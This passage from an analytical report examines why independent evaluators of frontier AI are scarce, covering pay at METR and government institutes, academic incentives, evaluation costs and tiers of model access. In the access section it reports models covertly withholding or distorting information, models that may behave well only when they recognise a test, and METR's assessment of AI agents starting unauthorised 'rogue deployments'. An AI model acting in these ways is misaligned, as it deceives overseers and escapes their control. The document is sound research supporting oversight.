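Liao gives the example of three researchers who evaluated agents at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and left to found a company that builds post-training tools for agents. Three people are too few to show a trend. Liao was also mainly explaining why companies that sell evaluations to software developers fail, and he exempts safety evaluation from that claim. The recent growth of Vals AI suggests that he was too pessimistic about the commercial firms. But his point about wages doesn't depend on whether those firms succeed, because post-training employers can outbid even a successful evaluation company.

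Liao's comparison concerns what an employer can earn from the work, which can be much less than the work is worth to everyone else. An evaluation that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model might prevent enormous harm, but the evaluator cannot charge the people who would have suffered it. Salaries will therefore stay below the social value of the work unless donors or governments make up the difference, as METR's donors have begun to do.

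### METR as a test of the pay explanation

METR has closed most of the gap in cash pay with top AI labs, so its recent hiring is close to an experiment on whether pay explains the shortage. METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page, and a comparison with OpenAI's advert supports this. METR's range starts about \$9,000 lower than OpenAI's and ends \$58,000 higher. It also reaches what Thinking Machines paid its technical staff in early 2025. METR still could not hire as many researchers as it wanted.

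UK AISI's highest salary is about \$183,000 at IBTimes UK's exchange rate, a little over a third of METR's, yet the institute has more than 100 technical staff. METR lists about 25, not counting its leadership. UK AISI's careers page also showed no open technical roles in November 2026, which suggests that its pay isn't too low to attract people.

Other differences could explain the contrast. UK AISI has a bigger budget and recruits at every level of seniority, while METR looks for accomplished researchers. London also has fewer rival employers than the San Francisco Bay Area. An empty vacancies page could mean a full team or a hiring freeze, and the institute may be losing senior people even if it can attract junior ones. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Yarin Gal, have both left those posts, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to money. Still, pay can't explain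 most of the institute's difficulties, since it has recruited more than 100 technical staff on these salaries. The allowance probably achieved much of what higher pay could by raising salaries from unacceptable to tolerable levels.

The best argument for the pay explanation is Chris Painter's point that METR has matched AI companies' salaries but not their shares. METR could test how much this matters by offering extra cash instead. An additional \$200,000 a year for each of its 25 or so technical staff would cost \$5 million annually, about 7% of the commitments it announced in August. If many more candidates then accepted its offers, the lack of shares was the obstacle. The companies might respond by raising their own offers, but the expense would be small compared with the harm of leaving important posts empty for a year.

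Shares cause a further problem when METR hires from the companies it assesses. An evaluator who still owns Anthropic shares could lose money by writing a damaging report about Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. A public listing would help, because new recruits could sell their shares before starting. It might also increase the number of candidates, since employees have a reason to stay at a company until they can sell, and afterwards some will be rich enough not to care about the salary. If this is right, METR should find it easier to recruit in the year or two after Anthropic and OpenAI go public, whether or not it raises pay.

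It is also too early to dismiss pay, because higher salaries may still bring new people into the field, though the effect will take years to show. METR's lowest advertised salary rose sharply at some point between April and December 2025. A security engineer who decided to retrain after noticing the change in December would hardly have been ready for one of METR's research posts by August 2026.

Until then, pay mostly affects where existing evaluators work, so a pay rise can solve one employer's problem and do little for the field as a whole. To use invented numbers, suppose that 200 people in the world can build good evaluations of frontier models. Of these, 80 test models for developers, 60 work for outside evaluators or governments, and 60 have moved to post-training. If METR outbids a developer for ten evaluators, independent evaluation gains ten people, but the total working on evaluation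 stays at 140. If METR instead attracts ten people back from post-training, the total rises to 150. In both cases, still only 200 people have the skill.

A hiring lead can find out which of these is happening by asking everyone who declines an offer where they went, how much they get in salary and how much in shares. If most went to post-training, low pay is taking people out of evaluation. If most joined a developer's own evaluation team, they still work on evaluations but are no longer independent of the developer.

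### Researchers who moved to METR in 2026

Three well-known researchers joined METR or announced that they would in 2026, and their cases show both how much money matters and how little such a move adds to the field. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in late August. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), he had enjoyed the work there but turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thought the stakes were so high. Some of his friends and family found his choice strange.

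Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he said he wanted "to work from the outside to ensure the public is informed about these risks". He feared that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Someone with that worry has a reason to prefer METR at almost any salary, because they can't be independent of a developer while working for it.

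The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from another non-profit rather than an AI company. In June he still described himself as chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety and helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. By November he and Engels were both on METR's list of technical staff, and Redwood had lost its chief scientist.

Engels and Benton show that some people will give up shares in an AI company for work they think matters more, but not how many would. Researchers who turn down METR usually tell nobody, so their decisions get less attention than a publicly explained refusal of OpenAI. People who have spent some time at a leading company can also better afford to leave than a new graduate with debts. Engels and Benton both made their announcements within weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, when the need for outside scrutiny was unusually easy to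 see. The same salaries might attract fewer people at other times.

All three were already working on AI safety before they moved, so METR hired them away from other safety teams. The public may still benefit, since METR publishes much of its work and isn't controlled by any AI developer. Even two or three such recruits are a large addition to a team of about 25.

METR's higher pay probably helped attract these recruits, even though none of them gave it as a reason. It is easier to take a job for moral reasons when it pays \$300,000 than when it pays \$100,000.

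### What higher pay would not fix in government

UK AISI has obstacles to hiring besides its pay scale. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but some posts require a security clearance. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. A British evaluator who has spent the past five years in San Francisco may therefore be ineligible for some of the most sensitive work. The same may be true of nearly everyone the institute could recruit from an American AI company.

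Applicants for technical posts also go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. METR's process can be about as long, but UK AISI has to check criminal records and complete basic personnel screening before it can appoint anyone, and a candidate with another offer may not wait. Ellie O'Shea, a recruitment consultant, told The Stack that a clearance makes people more valuable to later employers. That benefits UK AISI's staff but also makes them easier to poach.

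Governments can avoid their own pay rules by buying expertise from outside. METR has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, and it lists UK AISI among its supporters. Public money can therefore help pay an evaluator in Berkeley more than a government could pay the same person in London or Brussels. This is a sensible way to get a particular piece of work done quickly, but it increases the demand on METR's small staff and does little to build expertise inside government.

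CAISSI would need much more than a better pay scale. It has only \$10 million a year for testing, even though most of the leading AI companies are based in the US. In April 2026 the government hired a director and then fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the parent institute has also been CAISSI's acting director.

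The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. Candidates have to decide whether to join without knowing who will be in charge next year or whether anyone outside government will see their results. Someone who wants to inform the public, as Benton does, has little reason to apply at any salary.

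Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. Without a bigger budget, CAISI can't raise pay much unless it employs fewer people. If each evaluator cost \$250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 of them, with nothing left for computing. At \$500,000 each, which a METR evaluator might cost, it would cover 20.

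## What universities reward and what evaluation work needs

Higher pay mostly moves existing evaluators from one employer to another. Their total number grows only if new people learn the work. Universities are an obvious place to learn it, since they train most AI researchers and don't have models of their own to sell. But much of the work of building evaluations does little for an academic's career.

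Universities hire and promote researchers largely on how many papers they have published, where, and how often other researchers cite them. In computer science, the best places to publish are a few large conferences whose reviewers look for something new. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes this preference in software engineering research, where publishers, hiring committees and funders all favour novelty. Researchers who repeat an earlier study or maintain shared tools may get neither a top publication nor credit towards promotion. Software engineering and AI are separate but neighbouring fields, and a single department often judges researchers in both.

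The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from the tasks it can't. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies this idea to science, where the measurable task is getting a paper accepted and the neglected one is difficult verification. It also cites a 2016 model by Smaldino and McElreath in which weaker research methods spread without anyone cheating, because success depends on publications. These theories explain how good evaluation work could lose out, but not how often it does.

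Suppose a young researcher has 2,000 working hours in a year. *Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours of human labour, so the researcher might build two benchmarks of that size and publish two papers. The researcher could instead build one benchmark and spend the other 1,000 hours timing human experts, reading transcripts and repairing faulty tasks. That would produce a much better test but only one paper, so a hiring committee that counts papers would prefer the two weaker benchmarks.

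The table gives a rough judgement of how much academic credit each kind of work earns.

| Work | Usual credit |
|---|---|
| Launching a new benchmark | High: a paper, then a citation from each paper that uses it |
| Getting the top score on an existing benchmark | High, though it adds no new test |
| Exposing a serious fault in a famous benchmark | Good, if the fault is surprising |
| Writing expert tasks and timing skilled people | Indirect, as part of the benchmark paper |
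| Reading transcripts and checking scores | Low, unless it uncovers something striking |
| Repairing tasks after publication | Low, because the paper is already out |
| Testing each new model | Low |
| Building tests that must stay secret | Low, because few people can read or cite them |

### Evidence from 2020 to 2024

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of neglected work in AI. It reports interviews with 53 people in India, the US and Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and wildlife protection. The interviewees said that models brought prestige and promotion, and that well-cited papers helped people get AI jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes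 damage much later. In one case, an eye-disease model trained on clean images failed when real images had small specks of dust on them.

The 92% figure shows how common such trouble was, but career incentives were only one of many causes, which also included weather moving the cameras. Conflicting rewards led to a cascade for 32% of the interviewees overall and for only two of the 16 in the US. Just nine of the 53 worked in academia, and none of the projects tested a frontier model. So although the study is good evidence that data work lacked prestige, it is weak evidence about academic evaluators.

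Sambasivan and colleagues found that computer science courses used small, clean datasets and didn't teach students how to design data collection or train the people who label the data. An evaluator needs much the same skills to run a human baseline. One US faculty member told the researchers that computer scientists are never trained in data collection.

In *Reduced, reused and recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues found that a small number of institutions had supplied much of the data in use across machine learning. If the same is true of evaluations, most doctoral students' supervisors have never built one that other people rely on. Koch and Peterson later argued, in a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), that when only a record score leads to a high-status publication, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. That gives researchers a reason to use existing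 benchmarks rather than build new ones.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria from published research and interviews, then scored 24 benchmarks at 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each. A score of 15 meant the benchmark fully met the criterion, and 10 meant it partly did. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on the score. The researchers considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

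| Stage of the benchmark's life | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Design | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 9.6 |

These scores roughly fit the incentives. Reviewers can judge a benchmark's design from the paper, but they may never run the code. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no script that made it easy to reproduce the original results, and 14 had neither repeated measurements nor any reported statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, had the lowest overall score of the 24, even though the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all reported results on it.

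Reuel and colleagues offer a different explanation, that developers don't know what a good benchmark requires. This is plausible, because some of the missing items, such as contact details for a responsible person, take minutes to add. Their maintenance score is also generous. It covers whether someone checks that the code still works, whether users can report problems and whether there is a contact person. A benchmark could do well on all three without anyone correcting its wrong answers.

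### NeurIPS and the reward for new benchmarks

Academia no longer ignores benchmarks. NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that often did not fit among papers on algorithms. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. In 2024 the track was about as selective as the main programme, accepting 25.3% of its submissions (about 460 papers) against 25.8%. It is still much smaller than the main track, which received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 24.5% of them, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

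Universities seem willing to take credit for benchmark papers. University of Mannheim's *Two Papers accepted for NeuRIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* advertises the conference's A* rank and 25% acceptance rate, as a department would for any other NeurIPS paper. One announcement is slight evidence that academia rewards this work, but a popular benchmark also collects citations whenever someone reports a score on it.

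The NeurIPS track is the closest thing to an experiment on whether academic rewards can ease the shortage. It gave benchmark builders a prestigious place to publish, and submissions doubled in two years, but METR still could not find enough researchers in 2026. Some of the people who wrote those papers probably went to AI companies for the pay. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a finding that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many of the papers also concern medicine, science or other subjects far from dangerous capabilities. The track may also have mostly rewarded launching benchmarks, which is only part of what METR's staff do.

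After its 2025 review, NeurIPS reported that 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets. A quarter of the 851 authors it surveyed thought reviewing needed to improve, and their complaints included too much emphasis on novel methods over real-world impact. Of the 155 reviewers who answered, 11% had judged datasets from the paper alone.

Reviewers may find careful work hard to recognise even when they look for it. In NeurIPS's account of the 2025 reviews, the track's chairs explained that a dataset is seldom plainly incorrect, so scores tend to be high and close together. Papers of very different merit can have the same average score. A team that spends six months on a proper human baseline may score no better than one that skips it. Partly to deal with this, the chairs asked senior reviewers in 2025 to rank the papers as well.

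For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets and widened its scope to explicitly invite audits, reproductions, negative results and improvements to existing evaluations. A paper need not "beat a baseline". NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page also lists a separate call for work on reproducibility. NeurIPS notified authors of the new track's decisions on 24 September, so it is too early to know how much has changed. One simple check will be the share of accepted papers that introduce no new dataset, which was 16% in 2025.

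Much safety work will still be a poor fit for academic publishing. NeurIPS's 2026 rules require code and datasets for accepted papers to be public before the final version is due, and the call for papers lists no exception for secret tests. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could be dangerous to publish. An academic who builds the evaluations that METR or UK AISI most need may therefore have little to show a hiring committee.

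### Who repairs a benchmark after publication

Popular benchmarks need upkeep, as SWE-bench Verified shows. It contains 500 real programming problems, each with test cases that check whether a model's solution works, and AI companies used it for years to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had test cases that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page since September.

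The auditors picked problems that models had failed, so the rate of flawed problems is probably much lower in the other 362. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 flawed problems, so even if all the others were perfect, a model that solved everything correctly could score as little as 84%. A higher score might partly reflect memorised answers.

SWE-bench began as university research, but OpenAI, whose own models competed on the benchmark, did this audit. OpenAI had the staff to do it and a commercial reason to care. A university researcher could perhaps have published the audit, but would have gained almost nothing from spending weeks repairing 82 problems. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) lists questions that have no agreed answer, including who maintains benchmarks, how often to rerun them and who pays for the computing.

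Academics do find faults in benchmarks when they can publish the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, runs AI agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions. Its team read the logs, discovered that one scaffold for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, leaked data, and removed the scaffold in December 2025. Their paper also reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the benchmark's original airline tasks. ICLR, another leading conference, accepted the paper for 2026. Academia therefore does reward one part of maintenance, discovering that a benchmark is broken, but it rewards fixing the benchmark much less.

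The case that academia neglects evaluation work is weaker for long agent tasks, because a handful of them can earn a publication at a top conference. ICLR also accepted ResearchGym, which has only five main test tasks, each allowing an agent 12 to 24 hours to do a piece of machine learning research. ResearchGym takes its problems from published papers and withholds the solutions, which saved a lot of work. Most dangerous capabilities have no such supply of ready-made problems, so someone has to write and time every task from scratch.

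### Benchmarks that last about a year

The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. About 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). At that pace, four such benchmarks could be launched and saturated in succession during a five-year doctorate.

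Academic publishing is slow by comparison. The 2026 NeurIPS track took submissions until 6 May and announced its decisions 141 days later, about a third of Tier 4's useful life. Someone who submitted a paper about Tier 4 that May would have heard back in the month Epoch declared the tier saturated.

When benchmarks saturate quickly, academics have less reason to repair them, though not necessarily less reason to launch new ones, since each saturated benchmark makes room for a paper about its successor. Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrected Tier 4 lasted about three months. The corrections were still valuable, because nobody could have trusted a score near 100% on the faulty set, but a researcher who needed citations would have done better to start on the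 next benchmark.

Tier 4 is an extreme case, and a saturated benchmark can still be useful for testing smaller models. That doesn't help evaluators of frontier models, who need to know what the newest model can do.

### What it costs to build and run an evaluation

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about \$40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than \$2 a run. But *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that most such budgets cover only one measurement of each combination of model and benchmark. Agents' results vary from run to run. On TAU-bench, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about \$320,000. The team has paused testing new models to work on reliability.

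Researchers used to reduce such costs by running only part of a test. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has about 14,000 questions, but a well-chosen 100 give nearly the same result. On some older tests like this, costs can be cut by a factor of 100 to 200. On agent benchmarks, the best methods cut costs only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, because every task is a long sequence of steps. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about \$9,500. Comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than \$150,000. OpenAI made a version without the execution step, at less than half the price, because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

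Some important tests are much cheaper to run. The article estimates that a single pass through METR's RE-Bench costs \$140 to \$840, which a university can easily afford. But the human baseline is based on 71 attempts by experts. At the \$50 to \$100 an hour that METR pays for similar work, 71 full eight-hour attempts would cost between \$28,400 and \$56,800. Donated computing would help with PaperBench but would barely reduce the cost of building another RE-Bench.

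Even the raw material for a security test can be unaffordable. A client asked EquiStamp to make a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has made public. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for \$50,000 to \$100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost \$1 million to \$2 million, before any work on a scoring program. Publishing the flaws would also spoil the test, since they would no longer be unknown.

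One frontier AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That might save money, but an outside evaluator cannot control what happens to the systems the model attacks.

Companies can spend heavily on benchmarks when the result helps sell a model. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The people who write hard test questions may be paid far less than their work is worth, but *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that nobody has yet compared the social value of an additional difficult question with what its writer is paid.

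### What departments and funders could count

A department could treat a well-maintained evaluation as ongoing research. A candidate for promotion might show that independent teams had reproduced the results, that human experts had completed the tasks and that developers or governments had used the test to make decisions. For secret evaluations, METR or UK AISI could write to the promotion committee in confidence about their quality. Judging maintenance by the number of repairs would be a mistake, because it would favour people who released faulty benchmarks.

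Funders have more direct control. With a \$300,000 grant for a new benchmark, they could hold back \$60,000 for an outside audit and two years of repairs. They could also require applicants to meet the checklist from Reuel and colleagues, who admit that someone could collect points on the easiest items. An audit by an independent team paid to look for errors would be harder to game.

People have tried parts of this. The widened NeurIPS track gives auditors somewhere prestigious to publish. Neurosymbolic AI Journal's *Call for Papers* accepts established benchmarks as well as new ones, although new ones are "of primary interest". Dozens of contributors have added data to Every Eval Ever, the EvalEval Coalition's shared format and public store for detailed evaluation results. It lets other teams reuse expensive runs and publicly records who did the work.

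Other ideas remain proposals. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* proposes publicly recognising universities and companies that contribute benchmarks, but recognising an institution may not help the employee who wrote the tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls for an observatory to track how quickly benchmarks saturate and who builds them. Neither proposal would change how departments decide whom to promote. Departments rarely publish their reasons for these decisions, so it is hard to tell whether any now give credit for maintaining benchmarks.

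A hiring lead can check how much academic rewards matter by looking at where applicants with doctorates fail. If they do well on statistics and coding but can't write a sound task or spot cheating in a transcript, universities probably aren't giving them practice in those skills. A funder could go further and pay for ten university posts in building and maintaining evaluations, each guaranteed for five years at a normal academic salary. Many strong applications would suggest that academic rewards had been keeping people out. If most of the ten people hired left for AI companies within a year or two, pay would be the bigger obstacle.

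## How limited model access keeps outsiders from learning the work

Ten university posts would give their holders time and a salary, but not access to the newest models. AI company staff use those models months before anyone else. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that were still unreleased in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By then, an employee could have spent three months learning to get the best out of the oldest one, which most outsiders had never used.

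Some argue that limited access causes the shortage because people learn elicitation by practising it, and practice on the newest models teaches things that practice on older ones can't. On this view, if only company staff get that practice, only companies produce experts, and everyone else has to hire from them or go without.

Nearly all the published arguments about access concern the quality of outsiders' findings, so the evidence about how access affects learning is mostly indirect. Poor access may weaken findings without affecting the supply of evaluators, since an expert who gets only the public version of a model may miss a danger but is still an expert. A trainee with full access may also learn a great deal while writing a poor report. The remedies differ too. More access for METR's most experienced staff would improve their reports at once, but it would produce no new evaluators unless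 trainees worked beside them.

### Eight levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a customer's account to a desk in the company's office.

| Access | What an evaluator can test | Skill it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers get it, with its safeguards | Getting past safeguards as an attacker would |
| Early interface with usage limits | Capabilities before release | Getting to know an unfamiliar model in few runs |
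| Version without safety refusals | Dangerous abilities that the safeguards hide | Telling inability from refusal |
| Full reasoning traces | Whether the model cheats or recognises a test | Reading raw reasoning and judging when to trust it |
| Further training | Abilities that prompts don't bring out | Training a model to show an ability without teaching it that ability |
| Internal activations or weights | Processes inside the model that its answers don't reveal | Linking internal signals to behaviour |
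| Training checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared and what rewarded it | Tracing misbehaviour to its origin |
| Employee-level access | The company's own claims about risk | Finding the right records and knowing which to believe |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, activations are the values it computes as it processes an input, and checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training. An evaluator with one kind of access may not have every kind listed above it in the table.

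Evaluation results depend partly on which version of a model is tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers (programs that stop dangerous requests), and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only (security blog ai.rud.is, 2026). Someone who measures Fable 5's hacking ability is therefore partly measuring the classifiers. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests fewer safeguards) and the raw reasoning. Outsiders without that access can't practise comparing them.

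Anthropic shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning by default to defend against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and brings a real improvement in high-risk abilities. METR's time-horizon suite takes about a thousand runs, so Anthropic could show a vetted trainee the full reasoning from a whole suite and disclose only about a tenth of that number. Ten trainees who pooled their transcripts would reach roughly 10,000, so the company would still need to choose trainees carefully.

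OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research in which the company trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. To judge whether this happened, an evaluator needs experience with a model both before and after such training, and a customer normally sees only the finished product.

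Outsiders sometimes get access to early checkpoints. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for release. They could test an unfinished model, but testing it doesn't show them the training data and rewards that shaped it.

### The case for deeper access

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in 2024, arguing that auditors need to examine a model's internals, along with documents and data about how the company built it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a short note by Apollo Research, one of the groups involved, gives the basic reason. Black-box tests cover only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas white-box methods examine its internals and can help explain why it behaved as it did.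 By May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) had a more urgent reason. A deceptive model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test, so its answers alone would be poor evidence of safety.

Companies may refuse deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for looking inside models and also discuss how to secure remote evaluations. Evaluators need privacy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a company could spoil a test if it saw the evaluator's private questions. Technical protections for both sides might therefore make companies more willing to grant deeper access, though they wouldn't by themselves teach a novice to evaluate models.

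Legal risk affects beginners more directly. A student who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a public model is acting much like an attacker, and the company may suspend the student's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other colleagues argued that outsiders also need a proper way to report flaws, as security researchers have for ordinary software. Both proposals would make it safer to practice on public models, but neither would give outsiders access to unreleased ones.

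Even with equal access, company staff might learn evaluation work better than outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses internal teams' deep knowledge of their own systems, which Apollo Research concedes outsiders can't feasibly match. But Apollo argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside organisation can develop those skills by working with several developers. That could also let it compare different families of models. Apollo admits that working across developers is possible only if outside review of training becomes normal, rather than something one cooperative developer permits.

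### One connection for several groups

In July 2026 testers told Axios that they often received a single rate-limited connection to an unreleased model and had to share it with other testers. They quickly reached the usage cap and couldn't run large or thorough evaluations in the time they had. This weakens their findings, but it probably harms learning even more, because testers must finish the required tests before they can use any remaining access for practice.

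If a company allowed 2,000 runs a week and four groups shared them equally, each group would get 500, half of what METR's suite needs. An experienced evaluator would use all 500 on the most important tasks. A trainee who wanted to try 20 prompts on each of ten tasks would need 200 runs, and few managers would give up 40% of their group's runs for that.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these limits to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A new organisation has to ask for sensitive access before it has had a chance to build the record of discretion that reassures companies about established ones.

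### What METR has done with deeper access

METR gained its access in steps. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, receiving both redacted and unredacted drafts and then asking for further non-public evidence (METR, 2025). In May 2026 it examined the section on automated AI research in a later Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey of how employees used the model. Although METR lacked the staff's inside knowledge, it contributed expertise missing from the company's argument, drawing on its earlier research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

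For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. No one could reach that conclusion through a public interface, because it depends partly on how well each company monitors its own agents. In its progress report, METR said that the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

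The companies had no right to veto the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations made it slower to contest redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. Chan's worry therefore applies even to the evaluator with the best access.

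METR's study of research speed at Anthropic went deeper and gave METR something close to an apprenticeship. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and records of AI spending, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It also met frequently with the two researchers it believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring AI's effect on research.

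The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the finding of a roughly doubled pace surprised METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also repeatedly changed its view of what might slow progress as it received more detailed information. These people were already among the best-informed outsiders in the field, so the study is good evidence that people with inside access learn things that even experts can't work out from public models.

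Much of that knowledge has stayed with the people who did the work. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern about speed is serious, since METR itself thinks faster progress could be dangerous. But without the redacted evidence, a student who reads METR's conclusion can't retrace how an experienced evaluator reached it.

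Outsiders learn less from short visits. The three who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that there weren't good methods for understanding what large groups of agents are doing. Someone will have to develop those methods, but few outsiders have records of such groups to practise on.

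### The terms of embedded evaluation

Embedded evaluation could give outsiders regular practice instead of occasional visits, but the terms vary greatly. Since mid-October, METR's team at Anthropic has had access broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News describes this as the top of three tiers, which only METR has reached so far. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

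OpenAI signed its first agreements a month later. The clearest comparison is between METR's position at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves contacts in advance and must be involved before other employees have substantive conversations with Apollo |
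| Publication | Without prior approval | Two reports, with a chance for OpenAI to request redactions |
| Grounds for redaction | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR will set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as thezvi reports, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR's proposal said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued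 OpenAI.)

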